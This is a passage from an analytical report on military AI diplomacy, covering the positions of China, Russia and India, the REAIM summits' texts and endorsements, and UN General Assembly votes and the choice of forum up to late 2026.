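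### A Chinese commentary on the refusal to sign

The readout does not explain why China chose not to endorse the A Coruña text. Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter who criticised Washington's "small-circle" rules, suggested several reasons in a commentary that Geopolitechs summarised. Beijing Daily belongs to the city's Communist Party committee, but the commentary does not set out official policy.

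Jin argued that "responsible use" was too vague, that the text did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had developed military AI early, and that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. In Jin's view, the United States refused to sign because it wanted to protect its lead and avoid transparency. Jin also thought both countries doubted that anyone could verify the rules and saw little value in signing a text that dealt so poorly with concrete dangers such as battlefield misjudgment.

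Parts of this are unconvincing. China's own call for "prudent and responsible" conduct is just as vague. Jin also attributed the American decision to a dislike of binding rules, but the A Coruña text is not binding. The point about verification is stronger, but it better explains why a country would refuse to give up weapons than why it would refuse to sign. In 2023 China endorsed the Hague text, which was no easier to verify.

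According to the commentary, China needs room to deploy its own systems, which is much the same freedom Jin criticised the United States for wanting. If this remark reflects official thinking, China's refusal had at least as much to do with keeping its options open as with fairness to developing countries.

### Russia and the case for existing law

Russia opposes new rules more openly than China does. In its 2025 submission, it said it saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on AI weapons. It also rejected any "rules of conduct" for using them responsibly, at least for now. At the Geneva exchanges in June 2026, governments discussed options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

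The Russian Federation (2026) submitted a nine-page working paper for that meeting. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already restricts how armies may fight, whatever technology they use, and that it is too early to discuss bans because governments have not agreed on what "AI" means. It says any dialogue must include all states and decide by consensus. It describes the REAIM summits as "destructive" because it believes a narrow group of countries is writing standards there to impose later on everyone else.

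Some of Russia's arguments deserve to be taken seriously. Russia asked who decides whether a state's use of AI is "responsible", and by what criteria. Neither REAIM nor the Political Declaration provides a good answer. Russia also has reason to worry about standards that its adversaries write without it. If Western countries made "responsible" use a condition for buying chips or software, for example, Russia could lose access to them. A consensus rule would protect Russia, as well as smaller states that a majority might ignore.

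However, the organisers of REAIM excluded Russia because it had invaded Ukraine, and a consensus rule would let Russia block any result it disliked. Russia's legal argument is also inconsistent. Russia wrote that existing law is enough, but also that states cannot fulfil their obligations without "a unified and clear understanding" of how that law applies to military AI. Governments do not yet have this understanding, so by Russia's own reasoning they have more work to do before existing law can be enough.

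Russia rejects most of the terms other governments use to discuss military AI. In 2025 it objected to "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control", and to standards of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, on the grounds that they have no general basis in law. Yet it listed greater reliability as one way for humans to control a weapon, and in 2026 it praised reliability as an advantage of AI. Presumably Russia wants reliable weapons without a duty to prove that they are reliable.

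Russia's list of ways to exercise human control, from which each state would choose, is very broad:

- limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use;
- intervention by an operator, who could switch the weapon off;
- testing in realistic conditions;
- training for the people who use it;
- supervision of its manufacture and disposal.

The first two would restrict a weapon in battle. An army could instead inspect the factory, train its crews and call that human control. Russia also wrote in 2025 that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. It did not say that a person must run that system, so one machine might supervise another.

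Russia's view of human judgement is also unusual. Several governments told the UN that AI could leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning, while Russia argued that AI weapons could reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, fatigue or "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". This argument has some merit, since prejudice can lead soldiers to commit atrocities. But Russia did not mention that moral beliefs also lead soldiers to refuse unlawful orders.

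Russia's working paper cites the Secretary-General's report dozens of times, sometimes misleadingly. The report summarises what governments submitted, and uses phrases such as "the view was expressed" for opinions that it does not attribute to several states. One of these opinions was that consensus should guide any UN process, but Russia wrote that the report itself "underscores the need to conduct work on the basis of consensus". Russia had praised consensus decisions in its own 2025 submission, so the report may partly have been summarising Russia's view. Russia's claim that others share its objection to "responsible" use is better supported, because the report attributes that view to several states.

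Russia has tried to win over developing countries as well. In 2026 it wrote that "access to technologies for development purposes should not be restricted", a sentence almost identical to one in India's submission the year before. It has also emphasised its agreement with China, announcing after talks in Beijing that the two countries' approaches to military AI were close, according to Zhou in *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'*.

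China and Russia are not especially close in their position papers. They agree on technology access, the central role of the UN and their dislike of exclusive groups. But Russia thinks "responsible" use is a Western device for holding others back, while China often uses the term. People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu Cong again told the Security Council in November 2026 that humanity should use AI responsibly. China also called for "a universal international regime" in 2021, and it includes ethics and human rights in its principles, though Russia considers it counterproductive even to discuss them in this context.

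### India and access to technology

India's position falls between China's and Russia's. In 2025 it told the UN that it was "committed to the responsible use of AI in the military domain" and supported collective efforts to regulate it. It wanted those efforts to focus on how armies use AI, reflect "military reality" and avoid stigmatising the technology. At the Geneva exchanges in June 2026, Singh said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines".

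Much of the speech was about developing countries. Singh warned that new rules could entrench existing technological divides, and asked for "equitable access" to AI. India has long experience of this with nuclear technology. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales to India for decades. AI would be even harder to control without affecting civilians, because hospitals and weapons laboratories can use the same chips. India has also fought wars with its nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and has little reason to accept rules that would keep it permanently behind China.

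The same access can also help an army, which weakens this argument. In 2025, India asked states not to restrict technology for "developmental uses", but a seller often cannot tell whether a buyer will use a chip for farming or for missile guidance. India did not suggest a way to check, such as letting sellers inspect how buyers use the technology.

India was more specific about its objections. In November 2025 it voted for the UN resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India (2025) explained that it considers humanitarian law to govern war and does not consider itself bound by human rights law during armed conflicts, even when armies use AI.

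This is a defensible legal position. Humanitarian law contains detailed rules for battle, whereas human rights law generally allows officials to kill only as a last resort against an immediate threat. Soldiers could not fight a tank battle under human rights law alone. But the International Court of Justice has advised that human rights protections do not automatically stop in wartime. The disagreement matters most in long internal conflicts, where troops live among civilians and may use AI for surveillance and detention. India has several such conflicts, so this position would preserve more freedom for it than for a country that uses its army only abroad.

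India also criticised the growing number of separate initiatives, but more gently than Russia. NDTV reported that Singh saw a "real risk of fragmentation" and wanted smaller groups to "reinforce and enrich" UN work, not replace it. This position leaves India free to take part in such groups.

India has also begun to promote its own standard. Its framework for trustworthy AI in defence has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Singh suggested that the framework could inform wider international discussions, and India held an event in Geneva to present it. The United States promoted the Pentagon's five principles in a similar way, though India has so far not asked anyone to endorse its list. India's principles include privacy, which the American ones do not, but they do not explicitly require that people be able to switch a system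 off, as the American ones do.

### How the papers do on the five tests

China's 2021 request that humans be able to suspend weapons at any time is among the most specific in any of these papers. It would cover many more weapons than China's 2018 definition. A drone that nobody could recall would clearly fail to meet it, though China asked only for "efforts" to achieve this. Russia also made one fairly specific statement, that the official who orders the use of an AI weapon is responsible for it and should know how the weapon works. After an unlawful strike, investigators could ask who gave the order and what training that person had. India's statement that machines cannot take over responsibility rules out much less, since few governments would claim that they can.

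Russia's paper gives more detail than China's about how the state applies its principles at home. Russia's English translation of its 2025 submission mentions a 2022 armed forces concept on AI weapons, along with military regulations and training programmes on humanitarian law. But it doesn't describe the concept's contents, so other governments cannot tell whether the concept restricts anything. China called on all countries to improve their domestic laws but named none of its own that apply to military AI. At A Coruña it mentioned only that recommendations for its next five-year plan include stronger AI governance. India was still developing its framework in 2025 and was presenting it abroad by June 2026.

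None of the three offers outsiders a good way to check whether it keeps its word. China's "policy transparency" covers policies, which it could publish without revealing what its weapons can do. Russia wants any exchange of information to be voluntary and points out that states need not share the results of their weapons reviews. India has published the principles of its framework, but other governments would also need to know whether any weapon had failed an assessment under that framework.

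The three governments have mostly kept to the same positions in different forums. Russia has moved slightly, from opposing any new forum in 2025 to not objecting to a multilateral dialogue in 2026. According to Just Security, Russia would probably join a new UN process, if only to block anything it disliked. All of these papers were published under the current leaders, Xi, Vladimir Putin and Narendra Modi, so nobody knows whether a successor would keep the same positions.

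Russia's rejection of new rules and India's rejection of human rights obligations are easier to believe than most promises of restraint, because they win little praise abroad. A government that secretly planned to accept such limits would also have little reason to deny it. The statements are therefore useful evidence that the two governments are unwilling to accept these limits.

China's opposition to "absolute military advantage" currently does little to constrain it, because a country that is behind can keep building for years before the rule would affect it, whether or not it intends restraint. If China took a clear lead in military AI, following that rule would require it to hold back, and other governments would learn much more from whether Chinese diplomats kept repeating it.

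## How middle powers gather signatures: the REAIM summits

The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have capable armed forces and diplomats but are much less powerful than China, Russia or India, which can each publish a position paper and expect other governments to notice it. These middle powers have tried to shape the rules by inviting other governments to the REAIM summits and asking them to endorse a shared text. Their influence depends largely on how many sign, which gives them a reason to keep the text undemanding.

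### How hosts prepare a text

Most of the work of gathering signatures happens before the summit. The Dutch government presented a roadmap at the UN General Assembly in 2022, then consulted states region by region, talked to companies and held an expert workshop, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Before the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands ran five regional consultations with Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye, according to *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Five more followed in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York.

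*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises the 2025 consultations, in which the organisers asked governments why they had or had not endorsed the earlier texts and what they wanted next. The hosts could therefore estimate fairly well how many signatures they would lose by adding a new demand. Several governments said that having a national AI policy had made it easier to endorse, which suggests that a detailed text is hardest to endorse for states without such a policy. Many states that had rejected the Seoul text over its substance still came to the consultations.

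Under the programme Just Security described for A Coruña, ministers finalise the statement's wording on the last day, and the hosts then announce which governments have endorsed it. There is no vote, so a government that dislikes a paragraph can bargain over it beforehand or decline to endorse the statement, but it can't stop others from endorsing it.

A host could add a tough demand, such as outside inspection of testing centres. Most armed forces would refuse, but the few signatures would be much better evidence of restraint. Hosts have little reason to do this, because journalists report the total and a summit with twelve signatories looks like a failure.

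### Three texts and their endorsers

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action, 25 points | Blueprint for Action, 20 points | Pathways to Action, 28 paragraphs |
| Governments taking part | 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Endorsers | 57 | 61 | 35 at the close, later 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
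| Human role | "Human oversight", allowing for limits of time and capacity | Measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Decision support should not replace human judgement; involvement depends on context |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control over actions critical to their use | No mention |
| Steps at home | Write a national strategy | Write national policies; develop legal reviews | Train operators, test systems, keep audit trails, review weapons |

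The Hague figure is Just Security's count from March 2023. Reuters had reported "more than 60" on the day (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*). The attendance figure for Seoul comes from *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* (Lee), and the count of 61 endorsers comes from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024).

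Almost any defence ministry could accept the Call to Action. Its supporters recognised, for instance, that adopting AI too late could put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early could cause accidental harm. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, told Reuters that states could build whatever they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'". Israel still did not sign, although it took part. Austria, Brazil and South Africa, which all wanted to ban autonomous weapons, did not sign either. They may have seen the text as a distraction from a ban, which would mean that a host can lose signatures by asking too little as well as too much.

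The Blueprint for Action, published by REAIM (2024), was more demanding, and RSIS (2025) called it a step up from the Call to Action. Besides the clause on nuclear weapons, it named the uses of AI that deserved most attention, including weapons, targeting software and cyber operations, and ruled out transferring responsibility to machines. The number of endorsers hardly changed, but China, whose signature was one of the two that mattered most, dropped out. According to Just Security, it did so mainly because of the nuclear clause. The clause may not have driven away any other state.

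*Pathways to Action* contains more procedure and less principle. A defence ministry would have real work to do to follow its recommendations on training and record-keeping, although many of them have broad exceptions. But it drops the nuclear clause and the reference to human control over the use of force, so it is not simply the strongest of the three texts.

When the summit closed on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments had signed. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs had 45 on its list by early July. Some of the remaining governments therefore signed later, perhaps because their ministers needed approval from their capitals.

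Twenty-four of the 45 states belong to NATO, and another eight are non-members in Europe or the Caucasus, such as Ireland, Switzerland and Georgia. The remaining 13 include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Pakistan and Singapore, but only four African states (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three from Latin America (Chile, Ecuador and Panama). India, Israel, the United States and China are missing, as are Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and all three Baltic states.

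Some states moved against the trend in the totals. Austria, which had not endorsed the Call to Action, endorsed the 2026 text, as did Ukraine, which had not attended the first summit.

### Why fewer states signed in 2026

Lower attendance explains part of the fall from 61 signatures to 45. At Seoul, 64 per cent of the governments present endorsed the text. At the same rate, about 54 of the 85 governments at A Coruña would have signed. On this rough estimate, lower attendance accounts for seven of the 16 lost signatures, and greater reluctance among those present accounts for the other nine.

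Stronger content may have caused some of that reluctance, since Afina told Reuters that some countries were uneasy about more concrete policies. A government with no military AI policy might hesitate to promise audit trails that its defence ministry doesn't know how to keep. The Blueprint lost almost no support overall despite also being more demanding than its predecessor, but it mostly added principles, which are easier for a ministry to adopt than new procedures.

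The content of the 2026 text does not explain very well why some NATO members did not sign it. All of the European non-signers except Poland had endorsed the American-led Political Declaration in 2023, which also covers testing, training and auditing. Content doesn't explain China's refusal to sign either, since the text left out the nuclear clause that China had objected to most.

The worsening political climate better explains these absences. The American position had changed sharply. A Pentagon AI strategy from January 2026 mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle, Just Security noted, and called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about future relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. RSIS adds that Europeans worried in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland,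 a Danish territory. Poland and the Baltic states rely heavily on American protection from Russia, so they had good reason not to annoy Washington over a non-binding text.

The transatlantic explanation has gaps too. Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. Britain, Japan and South Korea, which depend on their alliances with Washington, signed as well. None of the allies that did not sign is known to have given this as its reason, so the only evidence is what unnamed delegates said and a pattern with several exceptions.

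RSIS also blames a loss of momentum on the summit's delay, since the organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025. The length of the gap alone cannot have done much damage, because only 17 months passed between Seoul and A Coruña, compared with nearly 19 between The Hague and Seoul. The delay probably mattered because, by February 2026, the United States had voted against the UN resolution on military AI and the Greenland dispute was at its height. An autumn summit would still have faced a sceptical American administration, but American allies might have found it easier to sign.

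The growth of UN talks may also have played a part. RSIS calls this explanation misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions. Those two governments may well see the summits and the UN talks as complementary, but the other states attending the summits may not. Afina reports that many states would rather discuss these matters at the UN, and a government that had just voted for a resolution there could reasonably see little need for another document.

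Politics therefore seems the most important cause, particularly for the United States and its allies. Content probably mattered more for governments with little experience of military AI.

### Which expert advice the ministers took

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM at the first summit to work out what responsible use should mean. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, and its 17 other members included lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers. One was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had asked at The Hague whether the approach was bound to fail.

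GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025, sets out three guiding principles: international law applies, armed forces need a systematic process for designing and testing AI throughout its life, and the people who use it must be able to make informed decisions. RSIS finds all three principles in *Pathways to Action*, but only two of the report's five core recommendations.

| Core recommendation | In the 2026 text? | What it would take |
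|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes | Each state acts alone |
| Adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life | Yes | Each state acts alone |
| Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | No | A treaty that includes the nuclear powers |
| Set up a permanent dialogue on military AI | No | A new body, with staff and money |
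| Create a central network of experts to help states build skills | No | Shared funding and someone to run it |

The ministers kept the proposals a government can carry out alone and left out all those that would need a treaty or a new institution. RSIS was not surprised, since nuclear powers do not want conditions on their arsenals and governments are wary of paying for new bodies. The omissions were deliberate, because the foreign and defence ministries of the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain had all commented on the Commission's draft. The ministries could let independent experts propose a nuclear treaty without having to defend it to their allies.

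RSIS may be slightly too harsh about the expert network. *Pathways to Action* encourages regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and contact directories, which could serve some of the same purposes. But nobody is required to set them up, and until somebody does, a small army looking for help would not know whom to ask.

### What the hosts gain

The first summit also answered a demand from the Dutch parliament. It resulted from a 2021 motion calling on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The Call to Action mentions neither autonomous weapons nor a treaty. The government could show parliament that it was leading on the subject without confronting allies that opposed a treaty. Still, the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, promised afterwards that the Netherlands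 would remain "a driving force" behind efforts to reach international agreements, and Dutch diplomats have since spent years on these talks.

The summits also suit governments that want to use military AI themselves. In The Hague, companies demonstrated robot dogs, and the Dutch government provided a "Responsible Innovation Hub" where they could show their products. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that Russia and China were moving very fast, which made it urgent to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. South Korea faces a hostile neighbour and a shrinking supply of conscripts, so it has similar reasons to want the technology. The text from the summit it hosted in Seoul stresses that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and development.

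A host also gains influence it would not otherwise have. Spain, which is not among Europe's leading military powers, presided over a text that Britain, France and Germany all endorsed. After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea used their position as hosts to bring the subject to the General Assembly, with much of the drafting and consulting already done.

Hosts can also choose whom to invite. The organisers left Russia out of the first summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia was absent again at A Coruña. Inviting it would have been awkward for European ministers, and it would probably have tried to weaken the text. But leaving Russia out meant that the summits could not influence an army already using new weapons in a major war.

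The hosts may still be sincere. A middle power can't win a race against the United States or China, so common limits would serve it well. But a host's endorsement is weak evidence of restraint, because the host helped write the text and is unlikely to have included anything it was unwilling to do.

### What Nairobi could change

In June 2026 Kenya announced that it would hold the fourth summit in April 2027. According to Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, it will be the first host from Africa and the first from the Global South. The original dates were 7 and 8 April, but in October Kenya's Ministry of Defence gave them as 14 and 15 April in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*.

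Kenya knows the process well, having co-hosted the Seoul summit with the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain and held the African consultations in 2024 and 2025. Hosting the summit brings it prestige, as it did for earlier hosts. Kenya News Agency's *Kenya secures hosting rights for global military AI summit* presents the choice of Kenya as a sign of the country's growing influence in technology diplomacy.

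The choice of host could widen the group, since so few African governments endorsed the last text. It could also change the agenda, because many of the states Kenya hopes to attract will buy military AI rather than build it, and they have different worries. During the 2025 consultations, UNIDIR had participants plan the purchase of three kinds of AI system. Many wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance after the sale, but most of them said their countries lacked the staff to do it. Participants also warned that without clear liability rules, buyers in the Global South might have no legal way to pursue a foreign supplier whose system failed. African participants were particularly concerned about armed groups getting hold of the technology. *Pathways to Action* mentions non-state actors in connection with data tampering but does not cover supplier liability.

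Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, thinks Kenya should not make another document its main aim. He suggests working groups to write guidelines on specific problems, a permanent forum for talking to companies, and regional meetings that do more to train officials. This is sensible, since a fourth text would either repeat the third or add demands that might drive away more states. The permanent forum also revives part of the Commission's advice, and limiting it to industry may make it easier to accept.

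It is harder to say whether the summits should continue. No major military power is now strongly engaged in them, and according to Just Security, this makes it harder for a norm to spread worldwide. The summits are failing if their purpose is to win promises from the countries with the most advanced military AI. The UN can reach more states, including Russia, and has begun its own discussions.

RSIS argues that REAIM was always an initiative of middle powers, which can keep it going without the superpowers. Middle powers have shown that they can find hosts and attract participants. Harjani also notes that the summits had produced specific areas of agreement, while the informal UN exchanges in June 2026 had not. The summits are better suited to technical matters, such as how to test a system, and companies can take part.

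Some evidence suggests that the meetings have had an effect. Governments in every region said in the 2025 consultations that they had made progress since 2024 on national strategies, procurement or legal reviews. Afina credits the "catalytic effect" of regional dialogue. But UNIDIR advised all three hosts and ran the consultations, with money from South Korea and Spain, so it was partly judging its own work. Many of these governments might have written a policy anyway, as AI became more important to their armed forces.

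The middle powers can probably keep the summits going, but they can't use them to restrain the strongest armies. The summits are more likely to help countries that are about to buy their first systems. For example, a working group in Nairobi could write a model contract that requires a supplier to share its test results, report faults and pay for certain failures. Governments could adopt it without waiting for Washington or Beijing to sign. They would still need the cooperation of American companies, which make much of the world's AI and could refuse to sell to a small buyer on those terms. At A Coruña, UNIDIR (2026) launched voluntary guidelines for the industry, with Microsoft among its collaborators, so at least one large supplier is willing to discuss the subject.

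## How states use votes and choice of forum at the United Nations

A government that dislikes the text of a REAIM summit can decline to sign it. At the United Nations, its options depend on the rules of the body discussing the subject. Governments therefore argue about where to discuss military AI as well as what to decide, and many prefer the forum whose rules or membership suit them best, which is called forum shopping.

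### Majority, consensus and invitation

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and an ordinary resolution passes if more states vote yes than no, regardless of abstentions. Under consensus, which the CCW uses, a state that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but a single objection blocks it. The UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and try to agree on recommendations, also works by consensus.

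| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What an unhappy state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly and its First Committee | All 193 UN members | Majority of yes and no votes | Vote no and probably lose |
| Disarmament Commission | All 193 UN members | Consensus | Block the result |
| CCW | 128 parties decide, others may observe | Consensus | Block the result, if it is a party |
| REAIM summits | Governments the hosts invite | Each government endorses or declines | Decline to endorse |

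Majority voting lets a large group of states act without the agreement of the military powers, but those powers can then ignore the result. Consensus keeps them in the negotiations but lets any of them block progress. According to Just Security, many states value consensus as a protection for their national security, which helps to explain why major military powers want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW, which decides by consensus.

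Consensus sometimes produces results. In 2025 a UN working group on cyber security agreed on a final report and a permanent successor, and the United States, Russia and Iran all accepted them. The Belarusian delegate took this as a sign that countries could still find common ground, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

### The votes since 2023

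The Assembly has voted on two series of resolutions, Austria's on autonomous weapons and the Netherlands and South Korea's on military AI in general. Resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command systems, belongs to neither series. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
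| 79/62, autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| New text, autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 in favour | Final vote usually in December |
| 79/239, military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 |
| 80/58, military AI, 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |

These totals can be misleading because they partly depend on which delegations are present. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 votes for Resolution 79/62 a record and said they highlighted the urgent need for treaty negotiations. Yes votes in the Assembly had risen from 152 a year earlier, but those in the First Committee had fallen from 164 to 161. The Assembly voted on the 2023 text on 22 December, when some delegations had probably left for the holidays. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) names five countries whose yes votes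 account for the rise from 161 in the committee to 166 in the Assembly: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. These countries had probably missed the committee vote rather than changed their position.

The 163 votes of October 2026 should therefore be compared with the committee's 156 the year before (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), not with the Assembly's 164. Even a rise of seven could come mostly from attendance. Support has been very high and roughly level since 2023.

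Votes against and abstentions are more informative than votes in favour. Abstentions on the General Assembly's autonomous weapons resolutions fell from 15 in 2024 to seven in 2025. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, which included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 resolution created no new forum and sent the work back to the CCW. Some governments had apparently objected more to the New York talks than to discussing autonomous weapons. India voted against the first resolution in 2023 but neither opposed nor abstained on the 2025 one.

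Votes against rose from three in 2024 to six in 2025. Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 text, and Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

States can also ask for separate votes on single paragraphs. The most contested paragraph of Resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly kept it by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Fewer states take part in paragraph votes, which explains much of the drop from the 164 votes for the whole resolution. But 19 states voted against the paragraph or abstained, compared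 with 13 on the whole text, so at least a few governments probably voted for the resolution without supporting the one paragraph that pointed towards negotiations.

### What governments say about their votes

A state can give an explanation of vote, a formal statement of its reasons. These explanations show that states with similar complaints may want different things. Mexico voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on some paragraphs. Its delegate objected that the sponsors kept using the phrase "responsible use" before UN members had agreed what it meant, and that countries already using military AI were shaping the norms for everyone else. Russia made much the same complaint when it voted no. But Mexico wanted clearer language on human control, while Russia thought the text exaggerated the risks of AI.

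Iran abstained on the resolution as a whole and voted against the paragraphs on responsible use, because it feared a few countries would monopolise the technology. Egypt belongs to the core group behind the resolution and voted for every paragraph, but its delegate said the text should not treat the opportunities of military AI as equal to its dangers.

Support for the autonomous weapons resolution is less firm than it looks. In November 2025 Britain spoke for 15 states, including Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Türkiye. They welcomed the resolution's support for the expert talks but insisted that any negotiations take place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and not prejudge the outcome, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). Poland and Türkiye later abstained in the General Assembly. The other 13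 neither abstained nor voted no, but any of them could block a treaty negotiated in the CCW.

South Korea co-sponsors the resolutions on military AI, which pass by majority, but wants any negotiations on autonomous weapons to take place under a consensus rule. This may be because the military AI resolutions have so far led only to reports and discussions, while negotiations on autonomous weapons could lead to limits on weapons that South Korea may want for its own defence. It may also sincerely believe that a weapons treaty without the major powers would achieve little, which would lead it to vote the same way.

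### Russia and the veto

Russia is the clearest case of a state that supports talks only where it has a veto. It has voted against every Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it also voted against ten separate paragraphs, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). A year later its delegate called the CCW the best place for the subject, saying it balanced humanitarian concerns with defence interests and included all the key states. He said moving the discussion elsewhere could undermine the experts' efforts.

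At the CCW's November 2026 review conference, Russia used the consensus rule to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate, which prevented the negotiations that most participants wanted.

Russia's praise for the CCW may still be sincere. A country that thinks existing law is sufficient has good reason to take part in expert talks while opposing a treaty, and a treaty that no major producer of autonomous weapons joined would leave those weapons unregulated. But other governments can infer very little from Russia's support for the CCW about whether it will show restraint, because Russia can take part in the talks indefinitely without accepting any limit.

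Iran also told the First Committee that the CCW experts were the most appropriate group for autonomous weapons, although it is not a party to the treaty and so has no veto there. It may be relying on other states to block proposals. It may also prefer the CCW's narrower mandate, since it complained that the Assembly's text blurred the difference between "lethal" autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons in general.

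### Why the United States moved from yes to no

*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. The United States' *Explanation of vote* gives three main reasons for opposing the 2025 resolution: Washington rejects "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over the technology and over American forces, and deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

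The resolution set up three days of discussion, open to governments, companies, academics and campaigners, and asked UN staff to write a factual summary. It imposed no controls, and the Dutch delegate said that the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint". UN staff put the cost at $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents.

The United States therefore objected to where such talks might lead, and this concern has some basis. The UN's cyber security talks began with temporary groups and have become a permanent mechanism. At the meeting where the United States explained its vote on AI, Cuba called for legally binding standards on cyber security. A government that wants no international rules on a technology may reasonably prefer to prevent talks from starting.

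Yet on the same day, the United States joined the consensus in favour of the permanent cyber mechanism. UN staff expected that mechanism to need about $980,000 in its first year, more than twelve times the cost of the AI talks. So the US government was willing to accept some UN discussion of a sensitive technology, even at a higher cost.

One difference is that the cyber mechanism works by consensus, which gives Washington a veto. But earlier in 2026 the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the Disarmament Commission, even though the Commission also works by consensus. Just Security reports that the Commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its working methods. Washington's position seems to depend more on the subject, AI, than on the voting rule. Klare links the American vote to President Donald Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence",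 and a government with that aim has little use for new UN talks on AI under any rule. The United States has continued to take part in the CCW talks, which began long before this administration and cover only autonomous weapons.

The change of administration in January 2025 explains the United States' switch from yes to no on both military AI and autonomous weapons better than the changes in the resolutions' wording do. The 2024 text on military AI requested governments' views, and the 2025 text added the Geneva meeting, so a government could consistently support the first and oppose the second. But the 2025 text on autonomous weapons called for less than its predecessor, since it set up no separate talks, and the United States still switched to no.

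The current US administration also votes against resolutions that have nothing to do with AI. In October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a First Committee resolution on the illicit trade in small arms, which passed 178 to 1. The same resolution had passed without a vote from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report. An American vote against a resolution on military AI is therefore weaker evidence of the US position on military AI than it would have been in 2024.

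In its explanation of vote, the United States did offer an alternative. It called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI, noted that its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons, and welcomed discussions with other nations "outside the UN". This is the language of norm competition, with Washington proposing its own practice as the standard and avoiding a forum where others could outvote it. A simpler reading is that the administration wanted to keep its own rules and had little interest in anyone else's. It had already stopped convening the states that endorsed the Political Declaration, and three months later it declined to endorse the REAIM text at A Coruña, so it was neglecting the two best places to persuade other countries to adopt American standards.

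The American delegate also objected in the committee to language on international human rights law, saying that this law is not relevant to military AI. India and Russia objected to the same language, so three governments that disagree on most questions about military AI all want to keep human rights law out of it.

### China's yes and its abstention

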